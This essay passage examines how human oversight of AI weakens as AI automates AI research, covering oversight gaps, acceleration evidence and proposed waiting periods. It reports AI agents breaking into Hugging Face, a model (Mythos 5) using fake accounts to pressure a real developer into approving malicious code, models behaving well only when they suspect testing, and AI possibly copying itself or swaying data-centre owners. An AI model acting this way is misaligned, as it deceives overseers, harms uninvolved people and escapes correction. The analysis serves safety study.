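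The most informative event would be a rival releasing something clearly better while a company is holding back for safety, which will happen sooner or later. If the company resumes the same week, people who say that competition removes the choice will have their best evidence yet. If it waits and its staff and investors stay with it, those people will have to explain why.

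## How long people keep control once AI helps build AI

All three readings assume that people build AI. So does the objection to the conquest analogy, which starts from the claim that advanced AI comes about only through human acts. This assumption is becoming less true. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because its model Claude wrote much of it.

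People still start and fund the projects in which AI helps build AI, and they can end them. But the case for human control was that people can prevent an AI from existing, without a fight, if they all decline to build it. If AI systems did the research themselves, it would continue even if people stopped working on it. Someone would have to stop the systems, and would first need to know that there was a reason to.

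### How the work changes hands

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems already write and debug much of the code for experiments and find patterns in the results. They have made less progress in choosing ideas, though in one early experiment they sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two ideas would score higher on benchmarks.

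When AI takes over a task, the researcher who used to do it usually checks the AI's work instead. People who once wrote programs now read programs that an AI wrote. Later they may read only the AI's summary of several programs, and eventually they may just approve a plan for a month's work. They can reject the work at every stage, but they know less about it each time.

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight the process needs and what people achieve. Anthropic warns that its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But quantity matters for oversight, because somebody has to read the bad lines too. An engineer who spent an hour a day checking code in 2024 would need eight hours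 to check eight times as much with the same care.

The gap can grow in other ways. People who stop working directly on a system lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot its errors. AI research might also come to use mathematics that people can't follow. A company that needs fewer researchers also employs fewer people who could object.

Automation can also narrow the gap. It frees researchers to spend more time on oversight, if their employers let them. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them around the clock, which human employees would not tolerate. Chan and colleagues compare automation to programmers' move from writing instructions close to machine code to using languages that a program called a compiler translates for the machine. Hardly anyone reads the translation, yet programmers can build much more complex software that still does roughly what they intend.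 The comparison is encouraging only if AI agents are about as dependable as compilers, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were less dependable than that.

### Control over how can go first

Automation weakens people's power to shape AI sooner than their power to stop it. A company could leave the design of its next model almost entirely to AI and still have full authority to cancel the model.

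Dario Amodei's defence of building AI depends on people's power to shape it. In his November essay, he argues that the danger depends on how carefully people train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, people who lose control over how AI develops also lose much of his reason for building it.

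The handover could go through these stages:

| Who does the research | What people still do | Control over how | Control over whether |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with AI tools | Choose ideas and check the work | Nearly complete | A company can stop by not doing the work |
| Mostly AI, with people steering | Set goals and check samples | Shrinks as the volume of work grows | Remains, but people rely on AI for much of what they know |
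| AI, with people approving | Pay the bills and renew permission | Mostly a formality | Someone has to step in, with little to go on |
| AI, which also runs the supply of chips and power | Nothing that the AI needs | None | None |

The leading companies seem to be somewhere between the first two rows, though the evidence on how fast they are moving is mixed.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

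AI generated half of Google's new code in early 2026, according to its parent company, Alphabet, whose figure Chan and colleagues cite. This shows how widely programmers use AI, but not how much it speeds up research, since writing code is only part of research and somebody has to check the result.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, went further in an interview published on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own. A lab's chief who praises AI's contribution is also advertising the product, so outsiders' measurements deserve more weight.

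The evidence of a speed-up is stronger at Anthropic, where a team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, which on a simple reading means the pace would have risen only 1.2-fold without it. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But its estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method, and the twofold estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

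*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum user's collection of posts begun in 2024, suggests another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody attributes that jump to AI agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, perhaps because the company adopted the same technique later. Epoch AI also finds that frontier AI progress sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

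METR may have seen evidence against this explanation, but outsiders can't check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Competition thus makes it harder for the public to learn how much of the work AI has taken over.

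OpenAI published more of its data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that its pretraining loss began falling seven times faster in February 2026, going from about 0.022 a year to 0.156. We can't tell from this who did the research. The curve would bend the same way if, as gw suggests, OpenAI had applied two years of human work at once. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits it tested on only a small amount of text.

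Two broader capability indexes show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from longer output.

AI is probably speeding up research at some companies, but nobody outside them knows by how much, so forecasts are very uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicts 99 per cent automation in about 2032. The second forecast would give people five more years to shape AI than the first.

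### Tests that a model can recognise

People deciding whether to stop need to know whether a model is dangerous, and they find out mainly by testing it. But models are getting better at recognising tests. In a November 2026 METR note, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like bait.

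A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, though it doesn't necessarily do so. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, but does something dangerous in one in every 50 other cases. If it suspects 950 out of 1,000 tests, only the remaining 50 can reveal the problem, and there is a 36 per cent chance that it behaves well in all of them. If it suspected none, the chance that it would behave well in all 1,000 would be about two in a billion.

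A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in July 2026, while the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer, who had nothing to do with the test, to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

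Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model thinks the test is a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, since the model may behave well because it suspects a test. So tests can more easily justify stopping than continuing.

A company under competitive pressure may see the results as a reason to proceed. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The company can proceed with more confidence if better training is the reason, but if the models behaved better only because they suspected a test, it has learned little about how they will behave in use.

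More automated oversight may not solve this problem. Developers typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning, but several properties that make this monitoring work are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei wants the law to keep people involved before AI research becomes fully automatic. Häggström (2026) quotes his proposal in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code for routine jobs such as filtering data. At the other, which he calls "full RSI", models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future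 ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Investors did not seem to think this would cost much, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026), although one morning's prices are weak evidence.

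The delay that a wait causes depends on how much better the new model is at research, because the company can keep using the old one in the meantime. Suppose research with the new model goes *v* times as fast. In a wait of *w* days, the company does work that would have taken only *w*/*v* days with the new model, so it loses

*w* × (1 − 1/*v*) days

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
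|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
| Twice as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days lost | 54 days lost | 81 days lost |

A wait therefore slows research only a little at first, but more once new models start to add a lot to it, which is when people most need the time.

Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from being unable to stop its AI, and calculates that the wait would gain 84 days (6 × 14). This assumes that no progress happens during the wait. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the gain would be only 42 days. A 90-day wait would then gain 270 days. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90. He now thinks 85 km/h would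 be more accurate than 50, and that the driver should stop. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 90-day wait unless its rivals have to do the same.

Waiting also lets people examine a model before it influences its successor, a benefit that Häggström's calculation leaves out. METR's eleven-week visit to Anthropic suggests how long this might take. At 77 days, it was within Amodei's range but more than five times as long as Anthropic's 14 days. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after that date. Evaluators already working inside the company could be faster, but 14 days would still be very short for such an assessment.

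The limit would also be hard to define. Lorica asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. A company could introduce a series of slightly better models, none "significantly" better than the last. Or it could use a new model for safety research or ordinary software and find that the results also helped it build stronger models.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed a limit on pretraining loss that, as Kaplan describes it, companies would commit not to cross until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Tying the limit to a milestone rather than a date gives companies a reason to improve their oversight instead of just waiting. But it could also push them towards reinforcement learning, which falls outside the limit and has alignment problems of its own, as Lorica points out. And if the milestone is judged by tests, models that recognise when they are being tested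 could make it look closer than it is.

### Who can switch off the data centres

Even if AI did all the research, it would need chips, electricity and buildings, which people would still own. They could stop its experiments by switching off the computers. Chan and colleagues also mention that a shortage of compute could slow the acceleration. Chip factories and power stations would take much longer to automate than programming, so people wouldn't lose all control as soon as AI took over the research. But people can own a data centre without knowing what the AI inside is doing, so ownership would let them stop the research without letting them control how it develops.

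Ownership also becomes less useful as the compute needed for a given capability falls. A government that only prevented companies from adding chips would slow progress, but stopping it would require taking chips away from the automated researchers.

The people who own the chips may also let AI decide how to use them. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop future versions of Gemini. Google can take back control, but someone has to notice that it should. If the agents' work brought in most of the company's income, managers would want strong evidence before interrupting it.

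People could therefore keep the ability to cut the power for many years after they had stopped understanding the research. But this would protect them only if they discovered the danger before the AI had copied itself elsewhere or gained enough influence over the data centre's owners to keep the power on, and without understanding the research they might not discover it in time.

### When recognition comes too late

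In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). This is sensible, but it requires people to recognise when this has begun. If self-improvement is a spectrum, as Amodei says, it may have no clear starting point. The dispute over Anthropic's July models shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has crossed a line, even one it drew itself.

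People who recognise the danger early can withhold their work. Engineers can resign, and companies can cancel projects that could not continue without them. If people recognise the danger only after AI has taken over the research, refusing to work no longer stops it. They would have to interrupt a process that was running without them, and they would rely largely on AI for information about it. By then, many of the people who understood the process would have moved on to other work.

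The Ayyubids lost a similar kind of control in Egypt. Sultan al-Salih had decided how to raise his soldiers, but after the coup of 1250 the Mamluk commanders bought and trained new soldiers without the old dynasty's involvement. Humanity would be better off than the Ayyubids as long as it could still cut off the AI's electricity.

Humanity's position would be closer to that of Tlaxcala in 1520. Tlaxcala's rulers could probably have destroyed Cortés's retreating army, but they misjudged what Spanish rule would be like and renewed their alliance with him.
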